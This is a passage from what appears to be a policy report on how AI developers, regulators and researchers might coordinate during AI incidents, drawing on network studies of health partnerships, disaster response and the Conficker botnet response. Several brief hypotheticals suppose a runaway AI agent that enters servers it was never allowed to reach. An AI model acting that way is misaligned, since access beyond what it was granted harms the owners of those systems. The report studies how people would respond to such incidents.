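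The ties on the map seem fairly accurate. Cen and colleagues checked 50 by hand and confirmed every detail they examined in 45. Four sources could no longer be checked, and one relationship had the wrong status. The bigger limitation is that public documents leave out confidential deals and private conversations. The filtered network also excludes individual people, so it can't show an engineer moving from a developer to a government institute. It also merges Google DeepMind with the rest of Google.

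Even a well-documented tie may not represent coordination. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face appears in 35 documents in the dataset, which classifies incidents as one type of relationship. Cen and colleagues leave incidents out of their main rankings, but anyone who reused the full network without removing them would count the attack as a tie between the two companies. The dataset is most useful for the formal side of the comparison, because it records contracts, investments and regulatory decisions, but it can't show whether the people who signed a contract would warn each other about a runaway agent.

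Co-authorship studies come closer to measuring informal contact, since people who write a paper together have usually communicated. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines the divide between AI safety, which it associates with technical control and long-term catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which focuses on fairness, accountability and present harms. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics. Their author network covers the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of the selected papers.

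Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of ties stayed within one field, either safety or ethics. This figure seems to leave out the ties of the 51% of authors who had used keywords from both fields. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their ties within their field and ethics researchers 68.2%, and these numbers produce exactly 83.1% if the calculation counts only ties among single-field authors. A measure that included the other authors might show a narrower divide.

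Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few authors who are well connected to everyone, rather than from brokers between the two fields in particular. Path lengths are better evidence of a divide, since only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

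Co-authorship maps miss a lot of cooperation on safety. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and company reports. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used different selection criteria, adding papers from 35 labs and other sources, and its list of organisations includes METR, Redwood Research and UK AISI. Even a wider collection can't include work that nobody publishes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies may keep safety research private to protect a commercial advantage or because writing a paper takes time.

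*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports "surprisingly little co-authorship" between five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six leading American universities. Their researchers may still talk often. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they exchanged results but published separate reports, so their cooperation created no co-authorship ties. The paper on chains of thought, by contrast, had about 40 authors, so counting every pair would add around 780 ties, including some between people who may never have exchanged a message.

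None of these studies surveyed actual contact among developers, regulators and researchers. Their data can show parts of the formal network and some traces of the informal one, but not how much the two overlap. A first survey could be small. Twenty organisations make 190 pairs, and if three of them refused to answer, 187 pairs would still include at least one organisation that answered. But if those three were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the missing pairs would be those between the leading developers.

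## What studies of multi-stakeholder partnerships found

Outside AI, researchers have surveyed who contacts whom in public health, construction and environmental policy. Most of these studies are small, and only a few mapped both formal and informal ties among the same organisations. The studies still offer some evidence on whether partnerships lead people to contact each other or form among people already in contact.

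### Two maps of the same partners in Cambodia

*Using Social Network Analysis to Evaluate Health-Related Adaptation Decision-Making in Cambodia* (Bowen, Alexander and colleagues, 2014) examines which organisations shape plans to protect Cambodians' health from climate change. The researchers interviewed 44 people from ministries, UN agencies, donors and charities in 2009. Their network analysis covers 30 of them, at most one per organisation, including 11 who worked for the government. Each respondent listed their organisation's partners on health and climate change, its informal partners on climate adaptation, and the organisations with the most influence over decisions.

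| | Formal partnerships | Informal partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 73 | 74 |
| Organisations on the map | 48 | 59 |
| Ties between different sectors | 73% | 73% |
| Ties between a state and a non-state organisation | 52% | 39% |
| Ties between two non-state organisations | 34% | 50% |
| Ties between two state organisations | 14% | 11% |
| Partner that respondents named most often | Ministry of Health (10 times) | UN Development Programme (8 times) |

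Respondents named the Ministry of Health most often as a formal partner, but nobody named it as an informal one. It also received the most nominations for influence, 26 of 93. A map of informal ties alone would therefore have hidden the organisation that respondents considered most influential.

The ministry's absence is weaker evidence of a gap between formal and informal contact than it looks, because the two questions covered different subjects. The question on informal partners covered climate adaptation in general, including farming and flood defence. A health official who talks to many people about malaria might never discuss irrigation. Bowen and colleagues suggest that people working on adaptation gave health a low priority.

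The line between formal and informal ties was also unclear. The question about formal partners, as printed in the article, didn't contain the word "formal", so some of the 73 ties may have been informal. Respondents' examples of informal contact included a climate change group that met monthly and drew 30 organisations, which resembles a working group without a charter. Others mentioned friends, such as those at the water ministry who passed on weather data promptly. The article gives totals for each map but not the number of pairs that appear on both, so readers can't calculate the overlap.

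Still, asking people reveals more about informal contact than reading documents does. In *From evidence to implementation*, Shang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 115 documents to map 83 organisations and groups with a role in promoting low-sodium salt in China. They found that many powerful government bodies had little documented involvement. But they recorded a tie only if a document described a working relationship, so they couldn't detect undocumented contact, such as phone calls between officials.

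### Who attended, and who held the partners together

A partner that signs an application hasn't necessarily taken part in preparing it. *Evaluating Global Health Partnerships* (Kamya, Shearer and colleagues, 2016) examines Uganda's 2013 application to Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries. Uganda wanted to introduce a nationwide vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer. The researchers asked whether working as a partnership had made the application more effective, more efficient and more fully Uganda's own. They began with people they knew had been involved and asked them whom they had worked with. This produced a list of 39 people, 11 of whom completed the network survey.

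The survey found a density of only 0.07, which Kamya and colleagues attribute mainly to incomplete data. The 39 people form 741 pairs, and in 378 of those neither person answered, so any tie between them would have been missed. The respondents' accounts of the meetings are safer evidence. Some reported that the Ministry of Education had signed the application but hadn't attended, even though Uganda planned to vaccinate girls in schools. Gavi's reviewers also noticed its absence. The researchers told the immunisation programme, which then included the ministry in planning meetings.

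The Ugandan partners had no written terms of reference, and a committee meant to coordinate them mainly made final decisions. Some respondents liked assigning roles as the need arose, while others wanted to settle them at the start. On average, 79% agreed with statements that the partnership had made the work more effective, and 63% with statements that it had made the work more efficient. Kamya and colleagues suggest that unclear roles explain the lower figure, but with 11 respondents, the gap amounts to fewer than two people.

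In 2001, the Australian state of Victoria introduced Primary Care Partnerships to coordinate the work of health services, local councils and organisations of family doctors. It funded a coordinator and project workers for each partnership to keep the partners in touch. In *A network approach for researching partnerships in health*, Lewis (2005) examined how far the partners' ties depended on these staff. She interviewed 19 people in a Melbourne partnership, including 11 of its 15 steering committee members, and 18 people in a rural one, including 9 of its 14 committee members. They named the people they had most contact with for their work, those they asked for strategic information about the partnership, and those they talked to about policy.

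Lewis then removed the three paid staff from each map. In Melbourne, the remaining interviewees were still connected, though the doctors' organisations had only weak links. In the rural partnership, a doctors' representative and a hospital representative lost all their ties to the other interviewees. The best-connected remaining person was an official in the state health department's regional office.

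This exercise probably exaggerates how much the partners needed the staff. Two of the three questions were about the partnership itself, and anyone with such a question would naturally ask the people who ran it. Deleting a coordinator from a map also does not account for the fact that, if the coordinator were dismissed, people they had introduced could start calling each other directly. Lewis claims only that the maps show the short-term effect of abolishing the partnerships. The result for the doctors is still plausible, because the federal government funded their organisations and so they had little financial incentive to join a state scheme.

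Everyone Lewis interviewed reported more contact with other agencies than before the partnership. One regional official had dealt more with the doctors' organisation in six months than in the previous five years. The chair of the Melbourne partnership recalled that relations were strained when agencies had to bid against each other for public contracts and tried to guess each other's offers. Because these agencies had been rivals, their experience is unusually relevant to AI developers. But a previous state government's policies had created the pressure to compete. The agencies may have become friendlier because they were competing less, which could have happened without a partnership.

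### Fit and conflict in construction projects

Construction firms work together under detailed contracts, so researchers can compare what the contracts prescribe with whom people talk to. Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *The interplay between formal and informal institutions in projects*, tested whether projects perform better when the two networks resemble each other. They studied three projects in Hong Kong and one in Germany, which cost between $23 million and $4.6 billion. For each network measure, such as density, they calculated

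fit = | informal value / formal value − 1 |.

If the informal density were 0.30 and the formal density 0.25, the result would be 0.2, where zero means a perfect fit. The researchers then compared these results with scores for time, cost, quality, the working environment, and health and safety. For density, the correlation with overall performance was −0.96, meaning that projects with a closer fit scored higher. For betweenness, there was practically no correlation (−0.03).

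A correlation based on four projects is fragile, and Wang and colleagues call their results only suggestive. The largest project, a road and tunnel in Hong Kong, had both the worst fit and the lowest score. Without it, the correlation for density weakens to −0.76, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong among three projects about 45% of the time. The researchers also measured the Hong Kong project's informal network differently. They asked task group leaders to name two frequent contacts each, whereas for the other projects they used time sheets or a survey of all project members.

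A more basic flaw in the formula is that it compares totals rather than pairs. If the contracts linked A with B and C with D, but in practice A talked only with C and B only with D, the densities would match perfectly even though no contact followed the plan. The "informal" network also included orders and regular meetings, because people found it hard to separate these from casual exchanges. The study therefore can't establish that informal contact works best when it follows formal lines.

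Interviews give more detail on how a contract affects contact between the parties. *Challenges with collaboration* (af Hällström, Bosch-Sijtsema and Poblete, 2024) used 45 interviews and 58 hours of observation to compare two large Nordic rail projects that were both meant to be collaborative. In the first, called Tram, two municipalities, two design firms and two builders all signed the same contract. In the second, called Rail, the public client had a contract only with the builder, which hired the design engineers.

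Rail's builder and engineers were working together for the third time and had become a close team while preparing their bid. The client never became part of that team. It had no contract with the engineers and almost no personal contact with them, and its rules on accepting hospitality kept its staff away from social events. Messages between the client and the engineers had to go through the builder, and the engineers weren't told of some changes to the schedule. The client and the builder also disagreed about what their contract meant. The client said it followed the spirit of the contract while the builder followed the letter.

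People on Tram found it easy to approach anyone in the project, and a shared office and regular coffee breaks helped. The common contract settled who paid for what, so people could concentrate on technical problems. But newcomers struggled to join the existing group, and staff who came in only a few hours a week were left out. Tension between the two municipalities had existed before the project, and it slowed some decisions.

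Af Hällström and colleagues conclude that formal and informal ties develop in a cycle. Contracts and meetings help people get to know each other, and their relationships then affect how they interpret the contract. Strong ties can also shut out a third party, as happened to Rail's client. The two projects were in different countries and had different clients, so the contract alone can't explain why relations were better in Tram than in Rail.

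### Committees and group activities

Policy researchers have studied larger networks, in which many participants disagree. Leifeld and Schneider (2012), in *Information Exchange in Policy Networks*, asked why some organisations but not others exchanged information about the regulation of toxic chemicals in Germany in the 1980s. Most earlier studies had attributed such exchange to shared views. Leifeld and Schneider count König and Bräuninger's *The Formation of Policy Networks*, which examined German labour policy, among these studies.

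Leifeld and Schneider started instead from the time it takes to find the right person to contact and decide whether to trust them. They expected organisations to use whatever easy opportunities for contact they had, such as a committee they both sat on, a third organisation they both knew, or another kind of information they already exchanged. They therefore predicted that two organisations would be more likely to exchange information the more committees they shared.

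The researchers tested the rival explanations together in an exponential random graph model, which also accounts for patterns such as mutual acquaintances. Opportunities for contact accounted for the effect of shared views once the model included them. Organisations with similar views seem to have talked mostly because they also had easy ways to do so. This is encouraging for anyone who wants opponents to share information, since giving them a place to meet is easier than changing their minds. But governments don't choose committee members at random. If a ministry appointed the organisations that were already advising it, shared committees would be correlated with contact without having caused it.

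In *The Effect of Collaborative Partnerships on Inter-organizational Networks*, Scott and Thomas asked whether taking part in 57 groups around Puget Sound, an inlet in Washington State, gave organisations more ties. A state agency set up under a 2007 law had founded or funded 34 of the groups to protect the local environment, and the other 23 were older. About 400 of the groups' roughly 1,000 members gave usable survey answers. Respondents could name up to five regular partners each for joint projects, joint planning and informal consultation.

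Two organisations were more likely to have a tie if they took part in the same group's activities. The effect was strongest for organisations that said a group had improved their access to information and resources and made them more aware of others. It was weaker for organisations that belonged to many groups. Scott and Thomas had expected this, because such organisations may already know everyone they need, or may drop an old partner when they gain a new one. If they swap partners, the group would change who is in contact without increasing the number of ties.

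The survey's design may have contributed to the weaker effect. Respondents could list no more than five organisations that they consulted regularly, and people in many groups would reach that limit sooner. Scott and Thomas set the limit to keep the questionnaire manageable and to focus on regular contact. As a result, the survey provides little evidence about acquaintances who speak twice a year.

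### Three explanations

Formal and informal ties could be related in three main ways: formal bodies may create informal ties, people who already know each other may found formal bodies, or each kind of tie may substitute for the other.

If formal bodies create informal ties, people should meet on a committee first and later contact each other outside it. The results from Puget Sound and German chemicals policy fit this pattern, as do the recollections of Lewis's interviewees in Victoria. Tram is another example because its contract put six organisations in contact and many of their staff in one office. However, a formal body can create ties only for members who attend. Uganda's education ministry signed the application but did not attend the meetings.

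If informal ties come first, the founders of a partnership should already know each other. In Uganda, respondents mostly trusted people they had worked with before, and many of these relationships came from an earlier trial of the HPV vaccine. But the trial was itself an organised project, so formal cooperation had also created informal ties, and which came first depends on how far back one looks. Knowing each other also doesn't always lead people to work together. A hospital representative in rural Victoria recalled that before the partnership, the agencies "all sat around and dreamed".

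If the two kinds of tie are substitutes, people should make more informal contact where no contract connects them. The rail case is a counterexample, because the client and engineers had neither a contract nor a relationship. Cambodia's Ministry of Health had many formal partners and no informal ones, but this may not be evidence of substitution. The difference between the survey questions could explain it, and Bowen and colleagues don't compare individual pairs. The Uganda case is better evidence, though it concerns rules more than ties. Without written roles, the partners decided informally who would do what, and only some of them were happy with the result.

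The idea that formal bodies create informal ties has the most support, although Herzog and colleagues found no significant link between prescribed and reported ties in the Ruhr. Substitution has the least support, but the clearest evidence against it comes from a single railway project. It is harder to tell whether formal bodies create contact or grow out of it, because none of these studies measured ties both before and after a body was founded.

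### Separating cause from selection

Suppose that a survey finds regular contact between 20% of pairs of future members of a working group on AI incidents, and between 10% of other pairs. A year after the group starts meeting, a second survey finds that the figures are 50% and 20%. Contact has risen by 30 percentage points among members and by 10 points among other pairs. The best estimate of the group's effect is therefore 20 points, because contact among members would probably have risen by 10 points without the group. The second survey alone would suggest an effect of 30 points, because it would include the 10-point difference that existed before the group started.

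This calculation assumes that, without the group, contact among members would have grown at the same rate as contact among everyone else. That could easily be wrong, since people often join a group because they expect to need each other soon. Several surveys before the group began would show whether contact among future members was already growing faster.

Researchers can be more confident if an outside rule decides who joins. A government might allocate places by lottery when too many organisations apply, or start similar groups in different regions in different years. In both cases, the organisations that had to wait provide a fair comparison. A law that covers only developers above a certain size also helps, because companies just above and just below the threshold are probably similar. The state created or began funding 34 groups in Puget Sound within a few years, which came close to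 providing such a test, but Scott and Thomas analysed only one survey.

Researchers could also see which contacts survive without a coordinator if one left for personal reasons and the post stayed empty for six months. Lewis could only imagine the Victorian partnerships without their paid staff. A departure due to retirement or illness would be a better test than a funding cut, because funders tend to cut partnerships that are already failing.

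Bevc, Retrum and Varda (2015), in *New Perspectives on the "Silo Effect"*, analysed 162 public health collaboratives to find out whether organisations prefer partners like themselves. A sample of that size makes chance a less likely explanation for a pattern, but a single round of surveys can't show whether members began working together before or after they joined, however many partnerships it covers.

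### Would AI developers behave the same way?

Rivalry is the most serious reason to doubt that these findings apply to frontier AI. A Cambodian official loses nothing by passing on a weather forecast, and builders on a shared contract are paid to cooperate. An AI developer that describes its own security failure may help a competitor win its customers. Some organisations in the chemicals study had opposing aims, but a lobby group often wants to give its opponents technical information because it hopes to persuade them. OpenAI has no similar reason to give Anthropic details of an unreleased model.

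Most of these studies are also small and rely on self-reports. Partners who depend on public funding have reasons to appear cooperative, and Bowen and colleagues worried that respect for authority had led Cambodian respondents to overstate the government's influence. AI developers might instead underreport their cooperation, since a company facing a lawsuit wouldn't want a record of whom it told about an incident. The surveys asked mainly about routine work, which people remember much better than a single worried call two years earlier.

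There is still a good case for using the results. Rivalry between developers affects only a small part of the network. If six developers deal with ten institutes, regulators, evaluators and universities, only 15 of the 120 possible pairs consist of two developers. The other 105 are more like the partnerships in these studies. A regulator and a company may distrust each other, but so did Rail's client and builder. Finding the right person is also about as hard in one field as in another, and outside researchers have this difficulty when they try to report a jailbreak.

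Small samples matter less for AI, because thirty respondents could include most of the organisations that handle frontier AI incidents, though they can't represent all the health organisations in a country. A survey could also test whether the pattern from Puget Sound holds for AI. If it does, another body would add little contact among Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which already belong to several of the same bodies, and more for an organisation with fewer memberships.

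Uganda's experience is a reason to count attendance as well as signatures. For the White House Accord, a record of who came to the signatories' meetings, and whether the companies sent engineers or lobbyists, would be more informative than the list of signatories. Victoria's experience suggests measuring how much contact goes through paid staff. If researchers at rival developers reach each other only through the Frontier Model Forum's employees, a staff vacancy could delay a warning even though all six companies were still members.

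## Planned and actual networks in emergencies

Before a disaster happens, emergency managers decide who should contact whom. Researchers can therefore compare the planned formal network with the contacts people made under pressure. Studies of ordinary partnerships rarely allow this comparison.

### Comparing a plan with a response

Researchers draw the planned network from the emergency plan, which usually names a lead agency for each job and sets out who reports to whom. They can draw the actual network from surveys, radio traffic, newspapers and situation reports (the regular updates that responders write during an emergency). They can then check whether both networks have the same actors and the same ties between them, and whether the agency officially in charge is also the one that others contact most.

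One way to compare the pairs is with a correlation. If *a* pairs have a tie in both networks, *b* only in the plan, *c* only in practice and *d* in neither,

correlation = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

A correlation of 1 means the networks are identical, and 0 means they overlap no more than they would by chance. The earlier example of seven actors had five formal ties and seven informal ties. Two ties were shared, which gives a correlation of 0.08. With three shared ties, it would be 0.32.

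Responders may depart from a plan because they have never read it or because they know it won't work, so a low score doesn't show that the response went badly.

### A plan that few people knew

Choi, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Local Emergency Management Networks*, surveyed the 22 public agencies and 10 voluntary organisations with a role in emergency management in Los Angeles during the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The 26 that answered said which organisations they considered most influential and which they dealt with directly. Choi could then compare the official network with the one people believed existed and the one they used. Choi ranked organisations in this last network by how many others named them, so that none could exaggerate its own importance.

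For public health and medical services, each network had a different organisation at its centre. The plan put agency 18 in charge, respondents thought agency 8 was the most influential, and agency 9 had the most contacts. (Choi numbered the organisations to keep them anonymous.) Three-quarters of the organisations said they understood the emergency plan only "a little".

Choi built on an earlier study with Ralph Brower, *When Practice Matters More Than Governmental Plans* (2006), which sorted emergency networks into four types. At one extreme, the official lead agency is also the one people consider most influential and the one most central in practice. At the other, which Choi calls incoherent, three different agencies hold these positions, as in Los Angeles. According to Choi, the 2006 study also found that 77.8% of public organisations thought they had a relatively large influence on emergency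 policy, while 54.5% of non-profits thought they had only a little. Yet most accounts say non-profits do a significant part of the work, so a plan that reflects official influence may understate their role.

Choi argues that a network works better when the official lead agency is also the one people contact. That is plausible, but the Los Angeles survey didn't measure how well anyone handled the outbreak. Some of its results also conflict. Choi describes management and command as the only function in which all three networks had the same leader, but also lists it among those where they differed. For public health, Choi writes that nobody identified the official lead agency, but the figures in the table are 12% and 13%, which would still mean that nearly nine in ten respondents didn't identify it.

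None of the 26 respondents' answers suggested that the six missing organisations were influential, and Choi concludes that the plan included them mainly for symbolic reasons. Including organisations for such reasons can delay the response to an emergency if someone spends an hour trying to reach one that would not have taken part anyway.

### Actors missing from the plan

The opposite mistake, leaving out organisations that turn out to matter, was common in South Korea's response to the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS. In *Public Health Emergency Response Coordination*, Ku, Oh and Kim (2018) found 16 groups of actors, such as clinics, hospitals and fire stations, in the plans and 34 in the actual response, so more than half were new.

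Ku and colleagues then compared the ties for four kinds of work. The correlation between plan and practice was 0.33 for managing patients, 0.31 for reporting suspected cases, 0.27 for diagnostic tests and 0.18 for investigating how the disease had spread. Investigation may have matched the plan least because investigators have to trace where each patient has been, whereas planners can decide in advance who must be told about a suspected case. AI incidents are likely to show the same difference, since a law can name the office that receives a warning, but the people needed to explain an incident depend on which systems the agent entered.

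Even with the 18 new groups added, the South Korean plans would have differed from the actual network. Groups that were already in the plans didn't use some of their prescribed ties, and they formed others that nobody had prescribed. The planners also overlooked several intermediaries between local and national bodies. These omissions are serious because an intermediary that planners don't know about is unlikely to get extra staff during an emergency.

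Large disasters involve too many organisations for any plan to list. In *Interorganizational Collaboration in the Hurricane Katrina Response*, Butts, Acton and Marcum counted more than 1,500 that took part between the storm's formation in 2005 and the end of the first week after it reached Louisiana. That many organisations can form over 1.1 million pairs. When planning for an event of that size, explaining how a newcomer can find the right person can be more useful than trying to specify who will talk to whom.

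### Coordinators whom nobody appointed

New York City had planned to manage emergencies from its Emergency Operations Center at 7 World Trade Center. On 11 September 2001, staff had to evacuate the building after the attack, and it collapsed that afternoon. According to an essay from the US Social Science Research Council, management of the response nevertheless continued without interruption.

*Emergent Coordinators in the World Trade Center Disaster* (Petrescu-Prahova and Butts, 2008) searches responders' radio traffic from that day for the people who did most to relay information and keep others from getting in each other's way. It separates those whose jobs included coordination, such as dispatchers, from those who took it on during the emergency. Radio traffic is unusually good evidence because most disaster research starts after the first hours have passed, when people may no longer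 remember exactly whom they spoke to.

The great majority of the coordinators had no formal coordinating role, but people who had one were much more likely to become coordinators. Both can be true because few people have such a role. Suppose that 200 people are on the radio and ten of them are official coordinators. If six of the ten coordinate and 24 of the other 190 do, then 80% of the people coordinating are unofficial, even though an official coordinator is almost five times as likely to coordinate.

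Petrescu-Prahova and Butts found this pattern both among trained emergency workers and among people such as maintenance staff who had to help because they were there. Appointing and training dispatchers is therefore worthwhile, but a communication system that only dispatchers can use would exclude most of the people who end up coordinating.

One reason others step in during a disaster is that official coordinators can receive more messages than they can handle. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts cite a 1969 laboratory simulation in which police sergeants, who normally had no central part in handling cases, began to collect information from everyone and pass it on. An organisation that insists on sending everything through one official would lose this help when that official is overloaded.

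Planned and actual networks also differed at the national level. *Measuring Performance For Collaborative Public Management Using Network Analysis Methods And Tools* (Kapucu and Demiroz, 2011) compared the response to the 2001 attacks with the Federal Response Plan, and the response to Hurricane Katrina with the National Response Plan, which had replaced the earlier plan. Both responses departed from the plan in force, so replacing the plan hadn't removed the difference. The comparison relied on newspapers, situation reports and organisations' own documents, so it has the same gaps as other network maps based on documents.

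Kapucu (2007), in *Non‐profit response to catastrophic disasters*, studied the relationships that public bodies and non-profits in New York formed in response to the attacks, and stressed that the two must work together closely for a response to be effective. Comfort and Kapucu (2006), who also studied the attacks in *Inter-Organizational Coordination In Extreme Events*, called for public investment in information systems that can handle intense demand for searching, exchange and feedback. Their recommendation fits the radio evidence well, because such a system can support whoever happens to be coordinating.

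### When the plan worked

Boston's response to the 2013 marathon bombing is the best evidence for formal planning. *What Have We Learned since September 11, 2001?* examined the city's emergency plan, along with newspaper articles and reports written during and after the response. It attributes the speed of the response to years of planning, an integrated communication system, and frequent contact between organisations through plans, training and exercises.

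An exercise can improve a response even if the real emergency is very different. A hospital manager who has spent a morning at an exercise with a police commander knows the commander's name and how to reach them. The exercise may also reveal that a phone number is wrong or that two agencies each expect the other to act first. In Los Angeles, an afternoon's exercise might have revealed that few organisations understood the city's plan.

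Boston is only one success, and a comparison with a similar city that hadn't held exercises would be stronger evidence. The bombs also went off at an event where police and medical staff were already on duty, whereas Katrina damaged the places responders had to work from.

Research on wildfires also suggests that earlier contact matters. Faas et al. (2016) describe communication between responders as developing more during the response than from a plan, but still influenced by earlier institutional arrangements. Responders bring their past relationships and opinions of each other to the fire. The effect of those relationships is as hard to isolate as in other partnerships. Two neighbouring fire departments might seem to cooperate because their chiefs are friends, when the real reason is that the fire crossed their common boundary.

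### The Conficker Working Group

The best-known case of informal coordination in cybersecurity began with almost no plan. In November 2008, malicious software called Conficker started to spread between computers that lacked a recent Microsoft update. It linked millions of them into a botnet, a network of infected machines that a criminal can control remotely.

Each computer infected with the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 internet domain names a day and contacted them for instructions. The worm's unknown author needed to register only one of those names to send new commands. But researchers who had worked out how the worm generated the list could produce it in advance and register the names first. They could then direct the infected computers to harmless servers, which also counted the infected computers.

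The security company FireEye had used this method against another botnet, Srizbi, but stopped after about two weeks because it cost too much. Stopping Conficker therefore required cooperation from the companies that manage domain names. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, explains how the defenders obtained it. The study is based mostly on interviews with 15 members of the group, who also reviewed the draft, so it is detailed about how they worked but less reliable about how well they succeeded.

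#### How the group formed

On 28 January 2009, the Shadowserver Foundation set up an email list for a small number of people, nearly all of whom knew each other. Around the same time, a Microsoft employee asked Rodney Joffe of Neustar, which managed .biz, to help block the domain names. Joffe asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed.

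On 3 and 4 February, many of these people met at a conference on domain name security in Atlanta, which the organisers had arranged before they knew it would be needed for the response to Conficker. By 12 February, 15 days after the first message on the list, the group had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days.

Trust made this speed possible. One member estimated that 80% to 90% of the participants would also be on the lists for other such efforts, and ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* called trust critical to the response. But the participants also needed control over domain names. Three companies, Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, together managed .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. Without them, a group with the same level of trust could have predicted the names but would have had to buy them one by one.

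#### What it achieved

In late February the author released a version, Conficker C, that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April. The names were spread over 116 top-level domains (the endings of internet addresses), including those of about 110 countries and territories. The group had less than three weeks to get the managers of these domains to help.

ICANN used whatever contacts it had. Some managers wanted a court order before blocking a name that someone already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Afilias could help with about a dozen countries at once because it ran their domains. In the end, the vast majority of managers cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked all the names.

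The work left little room for error. With a 99.9% chance of securing each of the original 250 names, the group would miss at least one on 22% of days. In March it missed two or three (the Rendon Group gives both numbers), and more computers upgraded to Conficker C. Nearly a million eventually did. Missing a name on the new list was less dangerous because each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, while computers with the older versions tried their whole list.

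Conficker C could also update itself directly from one infected computer to another, which the domain blocking couldn't prevent. On 8 April the author used this route to distribute another version, which installed fake security software and other malicious programs.

Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought that the Conficker Working Group had stopped the botnet's author from using it for a major attack. The blocking did make the older versions harder to command. But nobody knew what the author intended, so it is impossible to say how much damage the working group prevented. At least five million computers were still infected at the time of the interviews, and members described the effort to clean them as a complete failure.

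#### How governments fitted in

The group had few formal dealings with the US government. Individual researchers shared information with people they knew at the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, without coordinating what they said. Police agencies from several countries later followed the group's email lists. Most members who discussed the matter felt that the US government received information but didn't share any in return, although a few members did exchange information with personal contacts there.

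An FBI employee attended the Atlanta meeting, and the government funded the research institute SRI, whose analysis of Conficker was essential to the group. One member's description of the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge" is therefore too harsh. But neither contribution gave the group an official it could call who could commit the government to anything.

China's authorities, by contrast, agreed quickly to block the names under .cn and had the power to do it immediately. Some analysts said the authorities even took over names that already had owners without first checking who the owners were. The volunteers usually investigated such cases, and they restored the few legitimate websites they had shut down by mistake. Official power let China act faster but seems to have led to less care.

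#### The cost of informality

The trust that helped the group start quickly also kept useful people out. A researcher who joined more than a month late recalled that "nobody invited us". Members were reading SRI's analysis before anyone from SRI had joined.

Once the group needed managers of more than a hundred domains, it could no longer rely on old acquaintances. By late March its email list had at least 300 people, which made decisions difficult, and some members worried that Conficker's author might be reading it. The group split into smaller teams. Almost everyone thought this was an improvement, but the teams didn't always keep each other informed.

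The members were volunteers, many with full-time jobs, so nobody could order them to double-check a list. They also got tired during a containment effort that, according to ICANN (2010), lasted nearly a year. The advice members most often said they would have given themselves at the start was to prepare for a longer effort. Members said informality also had advantages, because nobody felt that a rival company could overrule them and the group could reorganise as Conficker changed.

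The Rendon Group and the core members recommended keeping the trust but adding formal elements. Their recommendations include hiring two or three people to keep track of daily work, keeping clear records and agreeing early how members may use shared data. They also recommended an official procedure for alerting the US government, because relying on personal networks is "not sufficient or prudent". A future group would have a leadership team with a formal way of making decisions, but also a consensus model without hierarchy. These are hard to reconcile, and the recommendations don't specify who decides when the members disagree.

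### Contacts, staff and practice

After Conficker, ICANN began setting up procedures that didn't depend on favours. It created a formal process for waiving fees during an attack and started work on naming a security contact for every country's domain. Someone with an urgent warning could then reach the right person without already knowing who managed the affected domain.

Contact lists go out of date, though. If a list has 40 names and one in ten changes jobs each year, about four entries will be wrong after a year and 14 after four years. Regular test calls are an easy way to find the wrong entries. Listing a job title and a monitored phone line with each name also helps, because somebody should still answer after that person has left.

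Liaison staff can deal with organisations that are not on any list. The radio study suggests that people with a formal coordinating job are likely to do it in a crisis, while the Conficker members learned that volunteers eventually drop much of the daily work. Frontier developers could each employ a few people to find the right contact at an unfamiliar company and stay in touch with that company until the incident is over. Rivalry may make developers reluctant to use such staff to warn each other, but it does not prevent them from warning a victim.

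These staff would need permission to act before all the facts are known. During an exercise, a developer could give them the address of an unfamiliar server that its agent has supposedly entered and time how long they take to reach someone who can disconnect it. If they find the right person in 20 minutes but wait two days for a lawyer to approve the call, the company would know to change the approval step in its plan.

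## Why contact stays informal, and how it becomes a formal body

Lawyers have several reasons to delay a call between two developers. The companies compete, so antitrust law limits what they may agree to. Describing an incident can also reveal trade secrets, create evidence for a lawsuit or help a rival win customers. And a company that pays to prepare for emergencies gets only part of the benefit. These obstacles don't all favour informal contact, and removing one won't turn private calls into a working institution.

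### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including unwritten ones. Two chief executives who agree by phone to delay their models therefore face at least as much legal risk as a consortium that writes the delay into its charter. They may face more, because a consortium can have a lawyer at its meetings. So antitrust law better explains why developers would not talk to each other at all than why they would talk informally.

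US courts mainly apply two tests. An agreement that does nothing except reduce competition, such as price-fixing, is called a naked restraint, and courts condemn it without asking whether it had good results. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it also benefits competition, for instance by improving their products. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

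Sharing information about threats is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend under antitrust law. If Google tells Anthropic which accounts are sending suspicious queries, neither learns the other's prices or plans, so a court applying the rule of reason would find little harm. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk grows if companies add commercial details, such as the date of an unannounced release, or jointly refuse to serve someone. A joint refusal is especially risky in distillation cases, because the suspected copier is usually a competitor.

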